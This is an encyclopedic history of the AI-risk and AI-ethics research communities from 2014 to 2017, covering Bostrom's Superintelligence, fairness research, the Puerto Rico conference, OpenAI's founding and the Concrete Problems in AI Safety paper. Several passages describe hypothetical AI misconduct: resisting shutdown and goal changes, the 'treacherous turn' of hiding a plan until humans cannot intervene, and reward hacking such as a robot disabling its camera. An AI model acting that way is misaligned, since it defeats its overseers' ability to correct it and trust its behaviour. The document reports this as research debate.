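# The AI-risk and AI-ethics research communities since 2014 and how their concerns entered the mainstream

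## The two research communities and their roots before 2014

The AI-risk community and the AI-ethics community are two groups of researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The first AI-risk institute dates from 2000, while AI-ethics researchers began to organise as a field around 2014, and both groups drew on older work. The AI-risk community, often called "AI safety", mainly fears a catastrophe from systems far more capable than any that existed when its members began to write. Such a system could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. The AI-ethics community mainly studies harms from systems already in use: discrimination, surveillance, bad working conditions and unaccountable power.

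### What each community fears

AI-risk researchers use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They worry most about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. What developers or users intend may not be good for people. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or all of humanity. By that definition, a system that faithfully served a dictator would count as aligned.

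In the stock example, from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, somebody gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. People who interfered would reduce the output, so it also has a reason to stop them. A tighter instruction does not obviously help. If the goal is to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely, the system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount slightly raises the odds of success, so it has a reason to keep counting with every resource it can get.

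The argument rests on two claims. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro added that systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Both claims matter most if a superintelligence would act as a maximiser, which is open to doubt. Burden and colleagues observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and they leave open whether advanced AI would.

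Since no superintelligence existed to study, the early AI-risk researchers argued from philosophy, decision theory and economics, and much of their evidence came from thought experiments. They proposed mostly technical remedies, such as working out how to specify a machine's goals or keep it correctable before anyone built it.

AI-ethics researchers start from systems already in use. For example, a company trains a hiring model on past applications, so that it scores new applicants by their resemblance to the people the company used to hire. If managers used to prefer men, the model learns to score men higher, and it can do so through clues such as a college or a sports club even when the data don't record sex. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) reviewed 1,570 papers and found that academic interest in fairness in employment rose after news came out in 2018 that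 Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool that favoured male candidates.

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups and how to measure and correct unequal treatment. It is the most mathematical part of AI ethics, which also covers labour, privacy and the concentration of power. Computer scientists work on these questions alongside lawyers, sociologists and journalists. They typically gather evidence by auditing a working system, giving it many inputs that differ in one respect and comparing the outputs. The remedies include corrections to the model, disclosure, legal enforcement and a decision not to deploy the system.

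The paperclip machine and the hiring model both do well on the target their makers wrote down but badly at what people wanted. The two communities handle that gap differently. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares them as research cultures. According to the paper, AI-safety researchers treat human preferences as something unknown that a machine should learn by watching people, so the designer does not have to decide what is right. Fairness researchers try to translate standards that human institutions already rely on into something a computer can follow, so they have to choose among standards and argue about the choice.

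### Early warnings about thinking machines

The fear of losing control to machines is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Turing (1951) predicted in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the worry a more exact form. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning, and so were already partly outside the programmer's control. Wiener also warned that a machine that acts faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone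 sees a reason to switch it off. The article gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A graver example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...", a problem alignment researchers still work on.

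The statistician I. J. Good supplied the other half of the later argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers have often quoted this proviso as a warning, but Good's own view was more mixed. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

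In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called Good's idea the "singularity" and wrote that it could lead to the physical extinction of the human race. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used the word, but he looked forward to the singularity and predicted it would happen in 2045.

### From a subculture to research institutes

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first mission was to build a safe superintelligence, which Yudkowsky called Friendly AI and thought achievable. Over the following years the institute shifted from trying to build superintelligence to working on the safety problem, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's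 aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2012 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The subject became more respectable as universities set up centres to study it. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential threats and other large questions about humanity's prospects. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Yudkowsky had started LessWrong in 2009, an online forum about reasoning well, where AI risk was a constant topic and many future researchers first encountered it.

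The forum's readers overlapped with effective altruism, a new movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its early supporters gave to global health charities, but some who compared causes by numbers in the same way concluded that reducing the risk of human extinction could do more good. If the future could hold a trillion lives, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on a simple expected-value calculation. The view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority became known some years later as longtermism. For people who accepted it, a small probability of an AI catastrophe was reason enough to work on the problem, and effective altruists became early backers of AI-risk research. Critics reject the calculation because both the trillion and the one in a million are guesses.

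### Why most AI researchers stayed away

Before 2014 most AI researchers regarded these ideas as fringe. The arguments had no formal framework or observations behind them, as Burden and colleagues concede of everything written before the turn of the millennium. Existing AI systems were narrow, and the field had a long record of promising human-like machines and failing to deliver them. The best-known proponents of these ideas also did little for their credibility. In a 2003 book, Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when Christian believers expect to be taken up to heaven. Rees still thought the risk worth studying, and nine years later he helped to found the Cambridge centre.

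Researchers also did not think human-level AI was impossible. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) reports a 2012–13 survey in which the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of it by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. The sample included attendees of conferences on general AI, who presumably took the idea more seriously than most. Even in this sample, the median date for a 50 percent chance was more than 25 years away, so a researcher could accept it and still see no reason to work on the consequences yet.

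In 1960 Wiener had met the more basic objection that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in, so people can always step in and change its course. He complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers on these grounds. Programs that learned were already an answer to the first half of the objection. Whether people could step in when it mattered was still a matter of argument, because there was no machine on which to test it.

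### Bias, from computer systems to advertisements

AI ethics grew from research on software that companies and public agencies were already using. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a paper on bias in computer systems, which they defined as systematic and unfair discrimination against certain people or groups in favour of others. Errors that affected people at random did not count, nor did systematic errors that harmed nobody. They sorted bias by its origin. Some exists in society before the system is built, some comes from technical constraints, and some emerges only when the system is used by people or in circumstances its designers had not planned for.

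Data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets, turned discrimination into a mathematical problem. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that deleting race and sex from a bank's data is not enough to stop its software from discriminating. If most people in a postcode belong to one ethnic group, a rule that refuses loans there works as a rule against that group, even if the data doesn't record ethnicity. American lenders had long done this by hand, a practice known as redlining. The three Italian computer scientists defined it precisely and tested their results on a German credit dataset.

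If blindness fails, what should a fair system do? Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which they presented at a conference in 2012, proposed that it should treat similar people similarly. Their motivating case was a tracking network that sorted visitors to a credit-card company's website into 66 market segments, which determined the cards each visitor saw. In their framework a measure d(x, y) states how far apart two people x and y are for the task at hand, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. The system M assigns each person a set of probabilities over outcomes, and it is fair if, for every pair,

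D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two visitors stand 0.1 apart in creditworthiness, their chances of seeing the better card may differ by at most ten percentage points. Within that limit the company may pursue its own interests as it likes.

This is individual fairness. The main alternative, group fairness, compares totals, for instance by requiring that the people who get the good offer have the same demographic make-up as the population. Dwork and colleagues argued that matching totals can hide blatant unfairness, because a company could meet the quota by deliberately picking the least suitable members of a minority. They admitted that their own proposal was also difficult to apply, since somebody has to supply the measure of similarity and people disagree about who is similar to whom. Choosing the measure is therefore a political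 question, of a kind that mathematical work in this field would often run into. They imagined that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they wanted it made public.

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) gave evidence from a system that millions of people used. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, had searched for her own name and seen an ad asking whether she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record for her. Sweeney then searched Google and the news site Reuters.com for the full names of 2,184 real people, with first names that earlier studies had linked to Black or white babies. On the site that carried more of the ads, a name associated with Black people was 25 percent more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest.

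Some names showed far larger gaps. On Reuters.com the word "arrest" appeared in 81 to 86 percent of the company's advertisements for people named DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, against 23 to 29 percent for Jill, Emma and Geoffrey. These are the extremes, and each figure rests on about two dozen advertisements or fewer. There were also exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name, at 81 percent, and Aisha, a mostly Black name, at 30 percent. The difference between mostly Black and mostly white names was still statistically significant, but its cause was unknown. The company said it had given Google the same wordings for groups of last names, regardless of first name, which raised the possibility that Google's software was reproducing a bias present in society.

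### Two contested labels

Neither community's name is settled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the plain meaning of the words, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the subject is biased hiring models, breaches of privacy or superintelligence. They find that people in the field often treat work on bias and privacy as marginal, and speak of safety as if it concerned only catastrophes from future systems. They consider this a consequential mistake, because the boundary of a discipline affects who gets funding and whom governments invite as experts. The name "AI ethics" also has critics, some of them inside the community, who think "ethics" suggests good intentions, whereas they want enforceable rules.

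The labels also don't divide people cleanly. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, one of the four researchers who compared the two cultures, worked at a Berkeley centre devoted to AI risk while writing about fairness. Pueyo, an ecologist, took superintelligence seriously but objected that the AI-risk literature treated a political problem as a technical one. Pueyo reached an AI-risk conclusion from an AI-ethics premise in a thought experiment where engineers have solved alignment, but the machines serve the growth of firms in an unregulated market and most of humanity suffers anyway.

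### Five signs of entering the mainstream

It is easy to assert that a concern has entered the mainstream, and hard to check unless one says beforehand what would count. Five signs leave a record:

- AI researchers accept the concern as legitimate, which shows in papers at their main conferences, answers to surveys and signatures under public statements.
- The press covers it. One can count articles, though the count does not separate serious reporting from ridicule.
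- Companies set up teams to work on it. A company can dissolve such a team as easily as it founds one, so staff, budget and lifespan matter more than the announcement.
- Governments create bodies or pass laws. A minister's speech is weaker evidence than an office with employees or a rule that binds somebody.
- The public shares the concern, as far as repeated polls with the same wording can tell.

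A concern can score well on one of the five signs and badly on another, and none of them measures whether the concern is correct or whether anyone has become safer.

At the end of 2013, AI-ethics researchers had a clear advantage in being able to appeal to existing laws, while AI-risk researchers had no comparable law to invoke. American regulators had long tested employers for "adverse impact", which can make an employer liable, regardless of intent, if one group fares less than 80 percent as well as another. But this law fitted the new systems poorly. As Sweeney pointed out, it protected a job applicant whose name brought up an advertisement suggesting an arrest only if the applicant had an arrest record and could prove that the employer had used the advertisement or the advertiser's records.

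## 2014–2015: The first conferences, letters and grants

Both communities became organised in the winter of 2014–15. On 12 December 2014 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers met in Montreal for a one-day workshop on fairness in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The workshop was a response to a White House call for research. Three weeks later AI-risk researchers met the heads of leading AI laboratories at a conference in Puerto Rico. This followed months of public alarm about superintelligence, which a book by Nick Bostrom had done much to spread.

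### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a dense work of philosophy that became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its central claim is that a superintelligence will probably bring catastrophe unless its makers take great care over its goals. The book applied the methods of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academia. Bostrom did not aim at deep originality, according to Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015).

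The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a machine of any intelligence could have any goal. In an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He thinks a machine whose only goal is to calculate more decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, because calculating pi is a much simpler goal. The thesis only concerns what is possible, so it does not show that engineers who try to build a benevolent machine will fail.

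Instrumental convergence implies that the pi machine, like the paperclip machine, would have reasons to resist shutdown and acquire resources, even if it placed no value on its own survival. It would also try to stop people from rewriting its goal, because with a different goal it would calculate fewer decimals. Bostrom adds that a machine among rivals of similar power may lose more than it gains by seizing resources, and that it may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals. The danger therefore depends on how far the machine's power exceeds everyone else's.

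That makes the speed of improvement important. Bostrom models it as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. At first human engineers supply the effort. Beyond a "crossover point" most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty grows as fast as the effort, improvement continues at a steady pace. Bostrom considers a fast or moderate rise likely enough to plan for, though he does not rule out a slow one. In a fast rise, a single project could pull so far ahead that its system could impose its goals on the world. Its makers would have little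 time to notice an error in those goals and could not correct it afterwards.

Testing the machine before its release may not help either. In one of the book's examples, a system aims to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do so by giving useful answers and earning money, and each improvement makes it more pleasing. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If people could still stop it, it hides the plan until they can't. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. This idea also makes his argument hard to test. If a safe machine and a dangerous one would behave equally well in the laboratory, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, and a sceptic can't settle the dispute by experiment.

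Specialists mostly disputed the claim about speed. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a journal review of the book (Brundage, 2015), collects three of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no one project could outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, an AI-risk researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology makes it progress faster, which casts doubt on the numerator of Bostrom's fraction. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, questioned the denominator. He suspected that growing complexity might stall AI research, which could also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than humans, are not superintelligent. If these critics are right, a machine with bad goals could still do harm, but other machines would have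 similar abilities and people would have time to react. Brundage thought that Bostrom had not settled the question of speed but had shown that researchers could no longer ignore the risk.

### Public warnings and the reply from AI researchers

The best-known warnings came from people outside AI research. In May 2014, shortly before the book appeared, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in the British newspaper The Independent, prompted by the new film *Transcendence*. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They added that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. Russell, the only AI researcher among the four, had co-written the field's standard textbook.

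Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, recommended it too and asked in a talk in China how people could fail to see the size of the challenge.

Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Khatchadourian points out that systems of the time could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the subject was really religion and that believers were using an end-of-days story to cope with the human condition.

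Andrew Ng gave the most quoted reply. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an early 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from the systems he was building to the ones Musk and Hawking feared. He compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", gives the remark at length. Ng allowed that Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, perhaps in hundreds of years, but thought it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he also said he expected robots to take people's jobs, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

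Brundage argued that critics who pointed to the weakness of current systems had missed Bostrom's point. Even if superintelligence was decades away, it could still call for research now, because the safety problem might also take decades to solve. This argument is a weaker answer to Ng's remark about productivity, because if nobody knows what a superintelligence will look like, early work on controlling it may be wasted, however serious the danger. The AI-risk researchers needed to show that they could do useful work in 2015.

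### The Montreal workshop

AI-ethics researchers did not have this problem, since the systems they studied were already in use. In 2014 they met in Montreal at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference programme, NIPS (2014), lists 37 workshops. One of the Friday workshops, which Ng and Bengio helped organise, was on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. On the same floor, Moritz Hardt of IBM and Solon Barocas of Princeton ran the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. In 2011, Hardt and other computer scientists had proposed that a fair system should treat similar people similarly.

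*Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas's abstract for the workshop, presented the event as a response to President Obama. At the start of 2014 Obama had ordered a 90-day review of "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of information about people. In the resulting report, the White House found that such technologies could do harm beyond the loss of privacy, and in particular that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it. It called for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination" and for research into the problem, at a time when AI-ethics researchers had no regular meeting of their own.

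The organisers asked the machine-learning community how a system could lose its discriminatory bias and stay accurate, and which formal definition of fairness was meaningful. They also asked whether a system could remain accurate after the public learned which signals it relied on. A bank that reveals how it scores applicants helps them to contest the score, but also to game it. Finally, the organisers asked how an outsider could test whether an existing system complied with a policy.

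Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, argued that enthusiasm for big data obscured what was inside it. According to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, she pointed out that a large dataset may contain many smaller ones in which the average pattern does not hold. Suppose that 90 percent of the people in a dataset belong to one group. A model that is right about all of them and only half of everyone else is still 95 percent accurate. That total does not show that, for the remaining tenth, the model may do no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers.

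The fullest first-hand account is *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a blog post by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who spoke on the closing panel. She recalls leaving her job in 2011 to study these questions, which were then, as far as she knew, "on nobody's else's radar". Italian and American computer scientists had already published on them by then, which suggests how scattered the field was. Two cancelled flights made O'Neil miss the opening, and she arrived in the middle of Wallach's talk. She liked Wallach's proposal that social scientists should work alongside data scientists, but doubted that it would reach finance, where nobody employed social scientists for such work.

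Several of the talks O'Neil describes dealt with problems that would occupy the field for years. Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created simulated web users, identical except for their sex, and recorded the ads Google showed them. The "men" saw far more ads promising jobs paying over $200,000, though most of these ads were for career coaching. As with the arrest ads Latanya Sweeney studied, the cause was unclear, because the advertiser might have paid to reach men. O'Neil also asked how long such a finding stays true, since Google constantly changes its software and the same experiment might come out differently an hour later.

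Sorelle Friedler presented a method that ranks people within their own group and then compares only the ranks. For example, a mathematics department that wanted 40 percent of its graduate students to be women would rank women and men separately and admit the top of each list. O'Neil recognised this as affirmative action and considered that a strength. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed using encrypted records to prove that an agency had applied the same algorithm to everyone. O'Neil noted that such a proof could not show that the algorithm was fair.

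David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who worked with civil rights groups in Washington, led a discussion about how to reach politicians. The participants decided that they needed striking cases of their own to counter the cherry-picked examples Congress usually heard. O'Neil explained that people respond to stories, "especially to stories with innocent victims". The workshop became a yearly event, and a conference now known as FAccT grew out of it in 2018.

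### Puerto Rico behind closed doors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run charity in Boston that Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, organised the Puerto Rico conference. The conference's main achievement was to bring prominent AI researchers together with people whom most of the field had regarded as fringe two years earlier. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier, as well as Google's director of research and a senior Microsoft researcher. From 2 to 5 January, they and other AI researchers talked with Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge and Musk.

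Much of the programme would have suited an ordinary policy conference, with sessions on the labour market, on how soon human-level AI might arrive, and on the law, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills somebody. The speakers on law and ethics included a former consumer-protection official and a specialist on autonomous weapons. Only one session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about Bostrom's scenario. No session had discrimination or surveillance in its title, and the caption of the group photograph names none of the people whose talks in Montreal three weeks earlier O'Neil had described. The two communities had begun to organise at almost the same time, with hardly any members in common.

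FLI kept the press out and barred participants from sharing each other's remarks without permission, with the stated aim of candid and constructive discussion. Headlines about AI at the time tended to be about either impending doom or a reprieve from it, so a researcher who expressed moderate worry in public risked seeing it published next to a picture of the Terminator. Later that year, Tegmark complained that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

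### A letter that almost anyone could sign

An open letter followed within days. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the first draft, according to the institute. Over 70 people had signed by 11 January, when CSER, the Cambridge centre Tallinn had co-founded, published the text in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signatories included DeepMind's founders, Hawking, Musk, Yudkowsky and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main association of AI researchers. More than 5,000 people later signed, including research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

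The letter is cautiously worded. It describes the progress of AI, raises the hope of ending disease and poverty, and recommends research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It does not define those pitfalls or mention extinction or superintelligence. Its plainest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It ends by saying that "there are concrete research directions that can be pursued today", which contradicts Ng's view.

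An attached paper on research priorities listed these directions. Some belonged to economics, law and ethics, such as the effects of automation on employment, liability for self-driving cars and the control of autonomous weapons. The paper sorted the technical work under four headings. Verification means checking that engineers have built a system to its specification, and validity means checking that the specification was what they wanted. Security covers manipulation by attackers, and control covers people's ability to correct the system once it is running. All four apply to a self-driving car as well as to a superintelligence, so a researcher could start on them without taking a position on Bostrom's argument.

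The letter's breadth attracted many signatures but makes them hard to interpret, since a signatory may have feared human extinction or merely wanted more reliable software. The letter is good evidence that leading AI researchers now accepted safety as a legitimate subject, but poor evidence that they shared Bostrom's fears. Musk took it as agreement that "AI safety is important", and within days he promised FLI $10 million for research.

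### Who paid, and for what

Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years, and held back $4 million of Musk's money for later. FLI's press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar 2015), describes some of the projects. Three teams would develop ways for machines to learn people's preferences by watching their behavior. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, would study how to keep a superintelligence aligned with human values, and Heather Roff would study human control over autonomous weapons. Dietterich wanted to build systems that detect situations their designers never anticipated.

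The largest grant went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre on AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the amount as £1 million, or roughly $1.5 million. The other 36 teams received an average of about $150,000 each, a small sum for a university laboratory.

The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. It had grown out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk had limited the first round to $6 million, and Open Philanthropy's staff judged that FLI would have to turn down good proposals. Musk had also required FLI to spend the money evenly over three years, which made it nearly impossible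 to use the full amount if any project was shorter. Open Philanthropy's broader aim was to build a field. FLI's call for proposals was the first formal one on the subject to explicitly seek out mainstream academics, and the staff feared that talented applicants would lose interest if FLI rejected them.

The same account lists doubts, including that the research might turn out to be useless and that attention to the subject might provoke counterproductive regulation. The staff found fewer very strong proposals than FLI had led them to expect. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly for that reason. Perhaps as a result, the winning projects included relatively little on deep learning, the technique behind the most capable AI systems of the following decade.

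GiveWell also disclosed close ties between the funders and some applicants. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and its previous director had become a GiveWell analyst. Another applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, who helped the funder review the first round, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Such ties are common in young fields, and GiveWell disclosed these voluntarily, but they meant that the first money for AI risk passed through a group of friends.

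### The founding of OpenAI

On 11 December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and a group of engineers and researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would build advanced AI itself. Ilya Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, left Google to direct its research. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do immense good or immense damage, and that nobody could predict when it would come within reach. When it did, they said, there should be a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI would not need to earn a return, would encourage its staff to publish, and would share any patents with the world.

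Altman expressed a more competitive motive in a May 2015 email to Musk that a later lawsuit made public. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

Musk, Altman, the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud-computing division and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, over 140 times what FLI had awarded in July. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI later said the non-profit had received about $130 million in donations.

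The first objections to OpenAI came from people who shared its founders' fear of AI. Musk had told the journalist Steven Levy at the launch that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that nobody could monopolise its power. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whom many effective altruists read, replied within days in the essay *Should AI Be Open?*. He granted that wide access helps if the main danger is one person misusing an AI that he controls. But if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, Alexander argued, wide access lets the least careful group build it, and more careful groups lose the lead that would have given them time for safety work.

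Bostrom later examined the same question in a paper on openness in AI development. He expected sharing research to have mostly good effects in the short term, but warned that in the long run openness could intensify a race in which developers accept greater risks to humanity in order to finish first. OpenAI became less open after 2018, but the objection remained that one more well-funded laboratory would speed up the race.

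## 2016–2017: Research agendas and first hearings in government

In May and June 2016, each community produced work that other computer scientists could test and debate. On 23 May, the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of a program that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. In June, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. By October, a White House report had cited both.

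### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office robot to illustrate five kinds of accident, defined as unintended harm that results from poor design.

Some accidents start with a wrong objective function, the formula for the score that a system learns to maximise. Suppose a robot earns points for moving a box across a room. If the formula leaves out vases, the robot will knock over a vase in its way to save time. The paper calls this a negative side effect. The designer can deduct points for broken vases, but she would also have to account for the walls, the electrical sockets and everything else a robot can damage. If she penalised all change to the room, the robot would also try to stop the office staff from moving their own chairs. She could instead penalise only differences from how the room would have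 looked if the robot had done nothing, but stopping suddenly is dangerous for a robot that is carrying something heavy.

In reward hacking, the robot scores well without doing the job. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

The problem of scalable oversight arises when a designer knows what she wants a system to do but can't check its behavior often enough. For example, an office cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Asking everyone in the office about every object would make it too annoying to use, so it has to work out from a few answers what people would say about the rest.

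Even with the right objective, a robot can do harm while it is still learning, which is the problem of safe exploration. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The problem of robustness to distributional shift arises when a robot learns its habits in an office and then goes to work in a factory, where some of them are dangerous. According to Conn's *Transcript* (2016) of a Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast, Amodei had noticed a milder case in real products, where speech recognisers trained on unaccented Americans in quiet surroundings did terribly with accents or background noise.

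### How leaving out superintelligence widened the audience

Amodei and his co-authors mostly set superintelligence aside, arguing that accidents can be discussed without such extreme scenarios, which tend to produce speculation without precision. Amodei told the podcast that he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system people had built. Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper.

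The paper opened the subject to researchers who agreed with Andrew Ng that superintelligence was as remote a concern as overpopulation on Mars, since they could still want a robot that didn't cheat. It also used the field's own vocabulary and proposed experiments that a graduate student could run. That summer X, a research company that had grown out of Google, told the White House that the problems it described were "the right technical challenges". Bostrom's institute at Oxford also adopted the new language, listing scalable oversight and reward hacking among its "shovel ready" research topics. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints both statements.

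A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small computer games. A learning program could see the points it earned, but not the separate score its designers kept of how well it did what they really wanted. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning points but failed the games that tested for side effects and reward gaming. This was expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with such problems. The failure was still useful because machine-learning researchers compare methods by their scores on shared tests, and the games were a first step toward such a test for safety.

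Some AI-risk researchers thought the engineering approach missed the hard part. Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote to the White House that machine learning had advanced by people building things and seeing what happened, and that nobody should approach a superintelligent machine that way. He wanted a theory that could predict such a machine's behaviour before anyone switched it on, even for a test. The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" do not include Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it, and the paper's example of a cleaning robot is poorly suited to studying it. Nobody knew whether solutions for weak systems would work for strong ones, and the paper appealed widely partly because it did not have to settle that question.

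### Open Philanthropy's first large grants

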